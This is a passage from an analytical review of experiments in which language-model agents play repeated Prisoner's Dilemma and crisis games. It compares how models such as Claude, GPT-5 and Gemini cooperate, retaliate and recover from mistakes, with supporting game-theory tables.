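Claude gave the same answers at every stopping probability. Llama changed only once, switching from forgiving some betrayals to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned that the game might stop, even with a probability of 1 percent. With these payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium down to δ=1/2, so Llama passed every test without adjusting to the length of the game.

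GPT-5 and Gemini adjusted most sensibly to the expected length of the game, and both moved in the direction that theory predicts, but neither reached an equilibrium. After betraying its partner, GPT-5 made peace 86 percent of the time when the game was likely to be long and 18 percent when it was likely to be short. Gemini went from nearly always opening with cooperation to doing so less than half the time.

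In another set of prompts, Pal and colleagues varied the temptation to defect. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10, a lone cooperator got 0, a lone defector got 10+x, and mutual defection gave each player x. The critical continuation probability is then x/10. Gemini opened with cooperation in all 50 answers at x=3 but in only 5 at x=9, while the other four models almost always did so at both values. At x=10, players have nothing to gain from cooperating because mutual defection gives them as much as mutual cooperation. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation every time, much as some players in the collective-risk game contributed to the fund at zero risk. Most of the policies were partners only up to x=5. For Forgiver, this is because a constant defector averages 5+x against it, which exceeds 10 once x is above 5.

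Showing the models two past rounds instead of one changed their policies again. Claude did not cooperate after a round in which both players cooperated if the other player had betrayed it in the round before that. GPT-5 usually kept cooperating after a betrayal if it had betrayed the other player one round earlier, as if the two cancelled out. Llama usually kept cooperating after one betrayal but never after two in a row. In a practically endless game, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were still partners, but Gemini and Llama no longer passed the Nash test.

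The strategy a model chooses also depends on single sentences in the prompt. The basic prompt already stated that a player's reward was its total number of points. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, while GPT-5 and Llama still began by cooperating. Adding "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally, and all of the million random opponents outscored these unconditional cooperators.

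Pal and colleagues also entered the policies in round-robin tournaments. Claude's won 12 of 15, but the margins were tiny. In the tournament based on the neutral prompt, nearly all pairs cooperated, so GPT-5 finished only just ahead of Claude, with 14.9793 points to 14.9792.

The method only records how a model responds to a prompt stating that a betrayal has happened. In the live games, no model defected except GPT-5, which did so in round ten when the prompt identified that round as the last. So the games couldn't confirm that the models would retaliate or forgive in the middle of a real match.

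### Higher stakes

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) instead infer the policy from the moves. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games in five languages. The payoffs were penalties of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection. When only one side defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. They then trained a classifier on simulated play by four standard policies and used it, together with simple rules, to label each model's sequence of moves. The classifier was 98 percent accurate on simulated games, and its labels were high-confidence for 81 percent of the players in the real games.

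The share of constant defectors fell from about 39 percent at the lowest stakes to 18 percent at the highest. GPT-4o changed most, from 49 to 21 percent, and Mistral Large hardly changed. In an evolutionary model with the same payoffs, constant defection instead rose to 97 percent. Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment training and to human habits in the training text, though they didn't test either explanation.

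Multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change the choices of a player who calculates, because the critical continuation probability and the required confidence in the partner are ratios, and the multiplier cancels. The game was also known to end at round ten, so defection is the only equilibrium whatever the stakes.

The evolutionary baseline changes for a different reason, which is that higher stakes make imitation less random. In it, players compare average payoffs and copy each other, and the chance that one player copies another is 1/(1+e^(−0.1d)), where d is the other player's advantage in average payoff. If the advantage is 4 points at normal stakes, the chance of copying is 51 percent at a tenth of the stakes and 98 percent at ten times the stakes. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors does slightly worse than they do, because each of them betrays it once. When imitation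 is precise, this small disadvantage is enough to stop tit-for-tat from spreading. A language model that plays one ten-round game isn't copying successful neighbours, so its departure from the baseline doesn't show that it reasons worse or is kinder than theory predicts.

Peaceful records make the labels ambiguous too. About a quarter of the confidently classified players fitted more than one policy, and the published shares count each of these players once for every policy they fitted. Grim trigger wasn't among the four policies, so the classifier had to label a grim-trigger player as something else. The researchers estimated that the stakes explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in a numerical ranking of the strategies.

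Language models do not always become more careful as a crisis becomes more dangerous. Huynh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three small open models and a much wider range of stakes, from a hundredth to a thousand times the normal level. Cooperation rose with the stakes at first, peaked at one to ten times the normal level, and then levelled off or fell. One of the models, Qwen3 8B, defected constantly in 26 to 29 percent of cases at the two highest levels.

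The experiment also multiplies all the payoffs equally, which keeps the ratios between them fixed, whereas a real crisis can make a surprise attack devastating for its victim and change little else. A player then needs to be much more confident that the other will hold back.

### Policies written as programs

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies in plain language, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into Python code. Before using such a program, anyone can read its policy directly instead of inferring it, or test it against an opponent that defects.

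Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game in game-theoretic terms. In the refine version, the model also criticised and rewrote its first draft. In the prose version, it planned for a situation such as a trade negotiation before it received a description of the game. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

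To find out which attitude would spread if users copied whatever worked, Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population:

1. Start with 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, a player draws one of the 25 strategies written for its attitude.
2. Every player plays a match against every other, and its total payoff is its fitness.
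3. Choose one player to copy, with a probability proportional to fitness.
4. Choose another at random, regardless of fitness, and replace it with the copy.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all 12 players have the same attitude.

If the attitudes did equally well, each would take over the population with a probability proportional to its initial share. An attitude that takes over more often than that has an advantage.

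When ChatGPT-4o's default strategies compete with four players of each attitude, an aggressive player earns about 22.8 points per round over its 11 matches, and a cooperative or neutral one earns about 27.1. The next player copied therefore has a 30 percent chance of being aggressive, while the player replaced has a 33 percent chance. This small disadvantage adds up over many steps, and aggression took over in 14 percent of runs, below its starting share of 33 percent. If eight of the 12 players are aggressive at the start, all three attitudes earn about 21.4 points, because aggressive strategies do better against each other than cooperative and neutral ones do against them. Aggression then took over in 66 percent of runs, close to its starting share of 67 percent.

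### Which attitudes take over

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition, where Willis and colleagues had used 100. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with an all-aggressive or all-cooperative population; the rest ended with an all-neutral one. The last two columns show results with noise, a 10 percent chance that a player's move is reversed.

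| Model | Prompt | Even start: aggressive / cooperative | 8 of 12 aggressive: aggressive / cooperative | Even start with noise: aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive with noise: aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Default | 14 / 53 | 66 / 19 | 16 | 59 |
| | Prose | 13 / 38 | 35 / 27 | 23 | 60 |
| | Refine | 19 / 48 | 49 / 30 | 28 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 4 / 49 | 36 / 24 | 15 | 41 |
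| | Prose | 14 / 42 | 41 / 30 | 17 | 61 |
| | Refine | 16 / 51 | 50 / 22 | 37 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 2 / 49 | 12 / 47 | 24 | 60 |
| | Prose | 5 / 48 | 32 / 38 | 28 | 64 |
| | Refine | 23 / 39 | 59 / 22 | 29 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 2 / 49 | 24 / 38 | 20 | 61 |
| | Prose | 24 / 47 | 65 / 19 | 40 | 77 |
| | Refine | 21 / 47 | 56 / 22 | 36 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 14 / 42 | 36 / 32 | 31 | 63 |
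| | Prose | 19 / 43 | 60 / 21 | 36 | 70 |
| | Refine | 27 / 40 | 62 / 18 | 32 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Default | 2 / 53 | 22 / 38 | 14 | 52 |
| | Prose | 12 / 45 | 46 / 28 | 31 | 66 |
| | Refine | 4 / 70 | 28 / 46 | 25 | 60 |

Without noise, aggressive strategies never took over the population more often than their starting share would predict. When populations started evenly split, noise made aggressive strategies more successful in every row of the table. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps these strategies because victims can't tell a deliberate betrayal from an accident.

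Zúñiga Bolívar stresses that, from an even start, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the 12 new combinations. An earlier version of the paper reported nine, but two of its strategy libraries for Gemini 3.1 Pro were incomplete, one containing only 7 of its 75 strategies. How often aggression wins is more informative than this count, which matters little because cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically, so which of them wins is nearly random.

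Zúñiga Bolívar also finds that the outcome correlates most strongly with the model's provider, but the prompt looks at least as important. When most players start out aggressive, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.6 to revise its own strategies raises the share of aggressive takeovers by 47 points, from 12 to 59 percent. The widest gap between any two of the new models on the same prompt is 34 points.

A population taken over by aggressive strategies can still be fairly cooperative. Under the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earn 1.00 point per round against each other, the payoff for constant mutual defection. After revision they earn 2.43, much closer to the 3 points for full cooperation. Revision made the aggressive strategies more successful largely by making them more cooperative, so they took over more often, but the resulting populations were more peaceful.

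A uniform population also doesn't have to be a Nash equilibrium, although these papers call it an equilibrium, because the process stops when only one attitude is left and never introduces a new strategy that might exploit it. Population size and the way strategies spread may matter too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Zúñiga Bolívar, Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models made collective outcomes worse in much larger populations, where strategies spread by cultural evolution.

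### Four Chinese laboratories

In the experiment with newer models, each provider's own model turned its strategies into code, so a model that codes badly could look more or less aggressive than it is. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) avoided this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to code the strategies of four Chinese models. The table shows how often aggression took over when there was no noise.

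| Model | Even start, default | 8 of 12 aggressive, default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 37% | 48% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 45% | 70% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 17% | 57% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 19% | 36% | 43% |

The first column averages 5 percent, the same as for the four American models in the extension. The laboratories differ more from each other than the two countries do, which is a good reason not to treat "Chinese models" as one kind of player.

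The evidence is weaker for the further claim that Kimi and Qwen resist aggression while DeepSeek and GLM do not. Results under the default prompt mostly fit it, but under the prose prompt Kimi's populations turned aggressive more often than DeepSeek's. Even under the default prompt, when there was noise and an aggressive majority, Qwen's populations turned aggressive most often of the four, at 77 percent.

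Zúñiga Bolívar checked the conversion by having DeepSeek V4 retranslate about a tenth of the strategies. The aggressive shares moved by at most 4 points, but cooperation came first in nine of 12 combinations, up from six. This was a mild test because the other nine tenths of the programs stayed the same.

A large number of runs can also give a false sense of precision. All 500 runs in a condition draw on the same 75 strategies, so they show very accurately how those strategies behave, but not how another 75 from the same model would.

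### Move by move against the classics

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), the models chose each move themselves. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, two model agents competed in tournaments with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random play. Participants produced offspring for the next tournament in proportion to their average payoff. The chance that a match would end varied between treatments.

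In matches that included classic strategies, Claude forgave and reciprocated, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, and OpenAI's models were more cooperative than the others. The models were older ones, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Some of the classic strategies defect, so these matches tested how the models respond to betrayal, which games between cooperative models don't do. But the models saw up to 20 past rounds, so a figure such as how often a model cooperates after a betrayal averages over many different histories and doesn't show how the model responds to any particular one.

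### When a betrayal can't be answered

All of these experiments use a Prisoner's Dilemma that continues after a betrayal. In a crisis game that ends with the first attack, only two of the five entries that Pal and colleagues measured would matter, the opening move and the reply to mutual restraint. GPT-5 cooperated 100 percent of the time on both, so two copies of it should almost never fight, but they fought in 19 of 20 runs of Chupilkin's game.

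Pal and colleagues state the payoffs in points that add up, use neutral letters, and let the victim respond, while Chupilkin does none of these. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them made the same model a reliable cooperator in one setup and a likely attacker in the other.

One plausible explanation is how much a player loses by trusting a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ=0.9, opening with cooperation is worthwhile if the partner has even a 6 percent chance of being a grim-trigger player rather than a constant defector. If the victim of a surprise attack loses 20 points instead of getting nothing, the required chance rises to 57 percent. Misplaced trust does even less harm in the populations of Willis and colleagues, where a player that cooperates in the first round against a defector loses one point by it, in a match where lasting cooperation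 earns 3,000. Selection there rewards strategies that recover well from a bad start, but a nuclear crisis may offer no chance to recover.

Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated after every outcome except a betrayal in the study by Pal and colleagues, but it usually resorted to tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's tournament, whose scoring gave no reward for mutual restraint. Researchers could find the point at which such a model stops opening with restraint by asking the five questions again about a game in which the first betrayal is final, and lowering the victim's payoff step by step.

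## Why two cooperative policies can fail together

If a crisis continues after the first attack, the two sides can still restore peace. Whether they do depends on how their policies respond to the attack, and policies that look equally cooperative in peaceful play can respond in incompatible ways. One mistake is enough to reveal the incompatibility, and language model agents can make mistakes just because the software samples their answers.

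### One mistake in a peaceful game

Suppose A and B both show restraint in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma until A attacks once by mistake. In the table, C stands for restraint and D for attack, and A's move is listed first.

| A's policy | B's policy | Mistake | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD |
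| Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | DC | DD | CD | DC | DD | CD |
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | DC | CD | DD | DD | DD | DD |

If A attacks B while both are cooperating, two win-stay, lose-shift players recover after one round of mutual attack. A did well by attacking and does it again, while B got the worst payoff and switches to attack. Both then do badly and switch back to restraint. Two tit-for-tat players keep taking turns attacking, since each copies the other's last move. Two grim trigger players never return to restraint.

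The mixed pair gets stuck in a three-round cycle. After the clash, A offers peace, but B copies A's earlier attack. A has lost out, so it switches to attack just as B copies the peace offer, and they are back where they were after the mistake. The same cycle starts if B makes the mistake. According to *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, the two policies conflict because tit-for-tat, once it has begun to defect, returns to cooperation only after the other player cooperates, whereas win-stay, lose-shift returns only after the other player defects.

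The mixed pair can't escape without another mistake. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, points out that two players who react only to the previous round can be in four situations, so if their rules are fixed, they must end up in a cycle of at most four rounds. He also calculates how often two tit-for-tat players would be in each situation if they sometimes misread each other. The next table applies the same method to all four pairs. It shows the percentage of rounds in which both players show restraint if each gets 1 percent of its moves wrong after a first round without mistakes.

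| Pair | δ=0.9 | δ=0.99 | Endless game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two win-stay, lose-shift players | 97 | 96 | 96 |
| Two tit-for-tat players | 86 | 47 | 25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift with tit-for-tat | 86 | 46 | 25 |
| Two grim-trigger players | 85 | 34 | about 0 |

In a game of about ten rounds, a bad fit between policies does limited damage because most games end before anyone makes a mistake, but it matters far more in a long game. In an endless game, the 25 percent stays the same however rare mistakes are, because the mistakes that restore cooperation become rarer along with those that break it. Accordingly, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give both the tit-for-tat pair and the mixed pair an average payoff of (T+R+P+S)/4.

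### Which of these pairs are in equilibrium?

A pair of policies can recover quickly from a defection and still not be an equilibrium. With T=3, R=2, P=1 and S=0, a player who defects against win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 points and then 1 in the round of punishment. Two rounds of mutual cooperation earn the same total, so defecting is better if there is any chance that the game will end before the second round. If P is 0.5 instead, the punishment deters defection whenever δ, the probability of another round, is at least 2/3.

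Take P=0.5 and δ=0.9. As long as nobody makes a mistake, every pair of players who use tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift is then a Nash equilibrium, and each player expects 20 points from lasting peace. A mistake separates the pairs:

- Two win-stay, lose-shift players still have no reason to change their policies. One who skips the round of punishment only delays the return to peace.
- In the mixed pair, there comes a round in which win-stay, lose-shift prescribes an attack just as the tit-for-tat player is about to restrain. Following the policy from then on is worth about 12.7 points. Holding back would restore peace and earn 20.
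- Between two tit-for-tat players, the one whose turn it is to attack can expect about 15.8 points from carrying on and 20 from forgiving.

Only the pair of win-stay, lose-shift players is therefore subgame perfect. In the mixed pair, the win-stay, lose-shift player has the same rule and the same payoffs, but its policy no longer supports lasting cooperation because its partner follows a different policy. Of the two policies, only win-stay, lose-shift is subgame perfect when paired with itself.

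Tit-for-tat won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but the players in them made no mistakes. In a large population with occasional mistakes, Imhof and colleagues find that win-stay, lose-shift takes over if restraint gives the other player more than twice what the restrained player gives up, and constant attack takes over otherwise. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the restrained player gives up 1 and the other gains 2, which is exactly on the boundary. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* compares all 16 fixed rules for replying to the previous round. Only three of them sustain full cooperation with a copy of themselves when mistakes are rare, and of those only win-stay, lose-shift can be a Nash equilibrium.

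Win-stay, lose-shift works well with a copy of itself but can do badly against a hostile partner. If the partner always attacks, win-stay, lose-shift still offers peace every other round and is attacked each time. If a player who offers peace loses 20 points when attacked, and each player gains 1 when both attack, the policy averages −9.5 points per round. Tit-for-tat takes the 20-point loss only once.

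The recovery also depends on both sides moving at the same time. Suppose they take turns and A attacks by mistake. B strikes back, and A offers peace. B has gained from attacking, so it attacks again, and the two keep repeating this cycle. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when players take turns and make errors, stable cooperation requires them to randomise after mutual defection. A policy that restores peace in a simultaneous crisis game may therefore fail in a crisis where each government waits for the other's move.

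### How pairs of real models might recover

The replies that Pal and colleagues collected from five models allow the same calculation for pairs of models. The table gives the average number of rounds, including the round with the mistake, before both sides show restraint again. The calculation assumes that either side is equally likely to make the mistake, that neither makes another, and that the models' play matches their replies.

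| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | 5.4 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

GPT-4o is missing because its policy was grim trigger, so it would never make peace with anyone.

Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would never recover from a mistaken defection, even though the model looks forgiving because it defected only after its partner betrayed it. The copy that defected by mistake cooperates in the next round while the other retaliates, and then they swap roles, as two tit-for-tat players do. GPT-5 gave almost the same answers, but it cooperated only about half the time after betraying its partner. Two copies of GPT-5 would therefore eventually defect in the same round, and both would then return to cooperation.

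Claude and Gemini would recover faster together than either would with a copy of itself. Gemini usually keeps attacking after a betrayal, which leads to a clash. After a clash, Claude always offers peace and Gemini cooperates 42 percent of the time. Self-play results would therefore give a misleading picture of how the two models interact.

These numbers are predictions that couldn't be checked in that study's live games. An experimenter could test them by replacing one agent's move with an attack and letting the game continue.

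### Partners that defect once or change midway

An older experiment did include a betrayal in live play. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models, all long since superseded, play ten-round games with each other and with scripted partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the other player scored 0. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

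GPT-4's partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every round after it, which earned 90 points, while returning to cooperation would have earned 72. Exploiting a cooperative partner for points doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, earning 80 points when constant defection would have earned 100. A single defection changed how GPT-4 responded to later cooperation, as it would under grim trigger.

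Akata and colleagues changed the names and order of the options, the currency, the cover story and the length of the game, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. When they told it in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected from the first round, so a failure to see the pattern doesn't explain its refusal to cooperate. It did cooperate again when told that players sometimes make mistakes. Whether a policy forgives may therefore depend on whether the prompt gives the agent a reason to regard a hostile move as an accident. In his nuclear tournament, Payne told only the affected player about each accident, so its opponent had no such reason.

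GPT-4's behaviour also depended on its partner. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated throughout, but GPT-4 defected in 70 percent of rounds against Claude 2. In the coordination game Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner took turns, so they coordinated only half the time. GPT-4 coordinated better when asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, so a model may need a prompt to use what it can predict about its partner.

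Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested language models with partners who changed strategy mid-game. When a cooperative partner switched to defecting, the models' cooperation immediately fell by about 20 percent, then slowly rose again. If the partner keeps defecting, cooperating more lowers the models' payoffs, so it is hard to count the rise as successful adaptation. When the partner switched to a mixture of cooperation and defection, the models' cooperation swung up and down by about 5 percent and gradually settled.

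That study's comparison with people is unreliable because only ten people took part and the paper's results are inconsistent. In its table, the models adapt in 3.7 rounds and the people in 5.4, but the introduction describes the models as slower. According to the text, people cooperated more in the long term, but the table lists 62 percent for people and 67 percent for the models. With the stated payoffs, a player who cooperates in 67 percent of rounds can average at most about 3.7 points. The table lists 4.0 for the models, which is impossible if both figures cover the same rounds.

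### No way of learning suits every partner

An agent that doesn't know its partner's policy might try to learn it during the game. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning method can guarantee this against every adaptive partner, even if the partner is always willing to forgive.

In their setup, Alice is the learner and Bob is her partner. The game goes on forever, Alice knows the payoffs, and only her long-run average payoff counts. Her regret is the difference between that average and the average she would have earned by playing the best fixed action from the start.

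An unforgiving Bob makes learning impossible. Suppose Alice can choose action 1 or 2. One kind of Bob gives her 2 points a round as long as she always plays 1, and another kind does the same as long as she always plays 2. After a single wrong move, either Bob switches permanently to a safe action that gives her only 1 point a round. Alice has to guess on her first move, and the best she can do is toss a coin, which gives her an expected average of 1.5 points a round. In a crisis, an agent could be in the same position if it doesn't know its rival's red line.

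Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider a more generous Bob. If Alice commits to an action for good, her long-run average score depends only on that action, whatever she did before. She can always recover by committing to the right action, but Bob can stop her from finding out which one it is. In the game they use for the proof, Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, and Alice gets 1 point when the choices match and 0 otherwise.

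If Alice's method eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled, then always matches one action that she is unlikely to have chosen. If her method never stops experimenting, Bob predicts how long she will stay with each action and starts to match it only after she is likely to have given up on it. If her method may do either, Bob uses whichever plan hurts her more. When there are N actions and N is at least three, he can always keep Alice's regret from falling more than slightly below ½((N−2)/N)², which is about 0.06 points per round for three actions and 0.32 for ten.

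This is a worst-case result. Bob knows Alice's learning method, though not her future random choices, and the proof doesn't require him to gain anything from frustrating her. Against some methods that randomly choose whether to settle, his strategy may be impossible for any computer program to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learning method could succeed against every computable forgiving partner.

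But Bob can be hard to learn about even if he isn't malicious. Suppose he plays the best reply to the action Alice has chosen most often. If she has played action 1 for 100 rounds, she must play action 2 for 101 rounds before he switches. If she tries action 2 for only 50 rounds, she will wrongly conclude that he will never switch. Many earlier learning methods rely on test periods of limited length, so they can fail even when the other player learns in this ordinary way.

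Kang's convergence proof avoids the difficulty by assuming that the partner's policy is among those the agent considers. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts only when he has a good reason, given his beliefs about Alice, but they leave finding a learning method that succeeds under this assumption to later work. Their theorem also assumes that Alice has unlimited time. In a ten-round crisis, an agent may not have enough time to understand even a cooperative and perfectly predictable partner.

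### Cooperating because the other side thinks alike

Two agents might not need to learn about each other if they know that they reason in the same way. In August 2026, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested this idea in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so neither player could punish an attack later. They told each model how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent.

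Their theory uses a number b, the probability that if one player changes its plan, the other changes in the same way. Suppose both plan to restrain. A player who considers attacking instead expects the other to attack too with probability b and to restrain otherwise. Attacking is therefore worth (1−b)T + bP, and restraint is worth R. Restraint is at least as good when

R ≥ (1−b)T + bP,

which gives

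b ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2. It equals the critical δ for grim trigger because the calculation is the same. In the repeated game, the attacker gets T in the current round and P in later rounds, which carry a share δ of the total weight. Here the attacker gets P when the other player has made the same choice, which happens with probability b.

As with δ, the threshold doesn't include S, but S matters if both players start out planning to attack. Switching to restraint is then worth bR + (1−b)S, which is better than P only if b is above (P−S)/(R−S). With S=0 this is again 1/2. With S=−20 it is about 0.95, so for any b between 0.5 and 0.95, mutual restraint and mutual attack are both stable. Two similar agents may therefore be able to maintain mutual restraint even if they couldn't have reached it from mutual attack. The numerical payoffs in the experiments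 all had T−R equal to P−S, which makes the two thresholds the same, so the experiments don't show what happens when the thresholds differ.

Philosophers disagree about whether b should affect a player's choice. Under causal decision theory, a player should attack because its choice does not cause the other's. Restraint can be the better choice under evidential decision theory, since a player's own choice is evidence of what a similar player will do. The models disagreed in much the same way. GPT-5.4 Mini attacked at every level of similarity, and at 100 percent it reasoned that both players would see that attack was dominant.

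Six of the nine models went from always attacking at 0 percent similarity to always restraining somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-4o chose almost at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 restrained 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity but not at all at higher levels. Each figure comes from only ten answers, but the models also responded to changes in the payoffs much as the theory predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised R to 5 and T to 6, the threshold fell to 20 percent, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate at much lower similarity.

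The models reasoned mostly about their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the total for both players. The prompt's wording still mattered. When the prompt gave the same score as a percentage of difference, Claude always attacked, and Gemma showed restraint only when the difference was zero. When the prompt only ranked the outcomes, as Chupilkin's prompt does, models supplied their own payoff numbers, usually the standard ones. GPT-5 may have done something similar in Chupilkin's game, basing its choices on payoffs the researcher never specified.

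In other games, low similarity can reduce cooperation. In Chicken, most of the models swerved about 90 percent of the time when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Gemma never swerved when told that the other player was 0 percent similar, because a completely different player could be expected to swerve. In the Stag Hunt, low scores made models less likely to take the risk of cooperating.

### A score that may mean nothing

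A similarity score is a good reason for restraint only if it helps predict how the other player will act in this game. Kundu and colleagues told models which test the score came from, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or difficult exam questions, but this made little difference to how much the models cooperated. In two versions, the score came from coin tosses or die rolls and so gave no information about either player. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a score but stated that it was unavailable.

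The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. Kundu and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers. They then asked each model to judge its similarity to another model from that model's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models often disagreed but still judged themselves highly similar. The table shows the average payoff when five of the models played each other with these scores. Constant mutual attack would give 1, and constant mutual restraint would give 2.

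| Source of the questions | Score based on matching answers | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-theory puzzles | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

Higher average payoffs don't necessarily mean more mutual restraint, because a one-sided attack gives one player 3 and the other 0, an average of 1.5. The highest average in any version was 1.80, when the models judged similarity from each other's explanations of their personality-test answers. GPT-5.4 Mini always attacking and the other four always restraining themselves would produce exactly the same average. A high similarity score can therefore lead a cooperative model to trust a partner whose policy doesn't depend on the score. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could also invent scores to manipulate an agent.

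Even an accurate similarity score wouldn't show whether two policies cooperate well together. The score compares what two players do in the same situation, but a mistaken attack puts them in different situations, one as attacker and the other as victim. Two tit-for-tat players are identical, yet after one such mistake they trade attacks forever, and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would probably do the same. Similarity can therefore help agents start out peacefully without helping them recover from a mistake.

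### Cooperative and hawkish instructions

A more direct test of how policies fit together would vary the instructions given to each side in a crisis, so that some pairs both receive cooperative instructions, some both receive hawkish ones, and the rest receive one of each. No crisis experiment appears to have done this. Chupilkin gave both sides the same neutral instructions. Payne made some players aggressors and others defenders, which changed their position in the dispute, but didn't also vary whether they had cooperative or hawkish attitudes.

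Matched cooperative instructions can work outside a crisis. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents played a ten-round bidding game in which both would save money by bidding low. Each agent's prompt included instructions to signal cooperation with a low bid, match the other's low bids and punish exploitation with a high one. It also included a warning that the other agent would see a signal only in the next round, so it might be worth keeping the bid low for another round. The agents lowered their bids step by step until they reached the best joint outcome. However, both had received the same detailed policy, which covered what to do if the other agent didn't respond at once.

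A general instruction to be cooperative may not be enough to make a group cooperate. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) studied groups of three agents who chose whether to contribute over ten rounds. Agents with selfish instructions soon all made the same choice. In groups with cooperative instructions, some agents kept contributing while others defected, even late in the game, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups stayed divided the longest. The cooperative agents had no shared rule for what to do when someone stopped contributing.

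The closest evidence on mixed pairs comes from the mixed populations studied by Willis and colleagues, where a program had little to lose from one bad start. A model in a crisis may also fail to notice which kind of opponent it faces. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models in a simulated US-China crisis were more aggressive than human experts and did not meaningfully distinguish between opponents with different characteristics.

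A crossed experiment should record each side's losses separately and include a version in which the game continues after an attack. That version would show whether an agent with cooperative instructions responds to a hawk or keeps holding back no matter what the hawk does.

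## How much outcomes vary and why

Even an experimenter who had tested every pairing of policies would not know whether the next game would end like the last one. Five things can change the outcome:

| Source of variation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Only the random sampling | Two copies of GPT-5 Mini fought in 15 of Chupilkin's 20 identical basic games and kept the peace in the other five |
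| Wording | The description of the same game | Neutral labels replace "Cooperate" and "Defect" |
| Model or version | The agent | A developer replaces a model with its successor |
| Partner | The other player's policy | A constant defector takes the place of a cooperative copy |
| Rules | The game itself | The players learn which round is the last |

A setup here is a fixed combination of wording, models and rules. Run-to-run variance is how much outcomes differ between runs of the same setup.

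### What an average of 50 percent can mean

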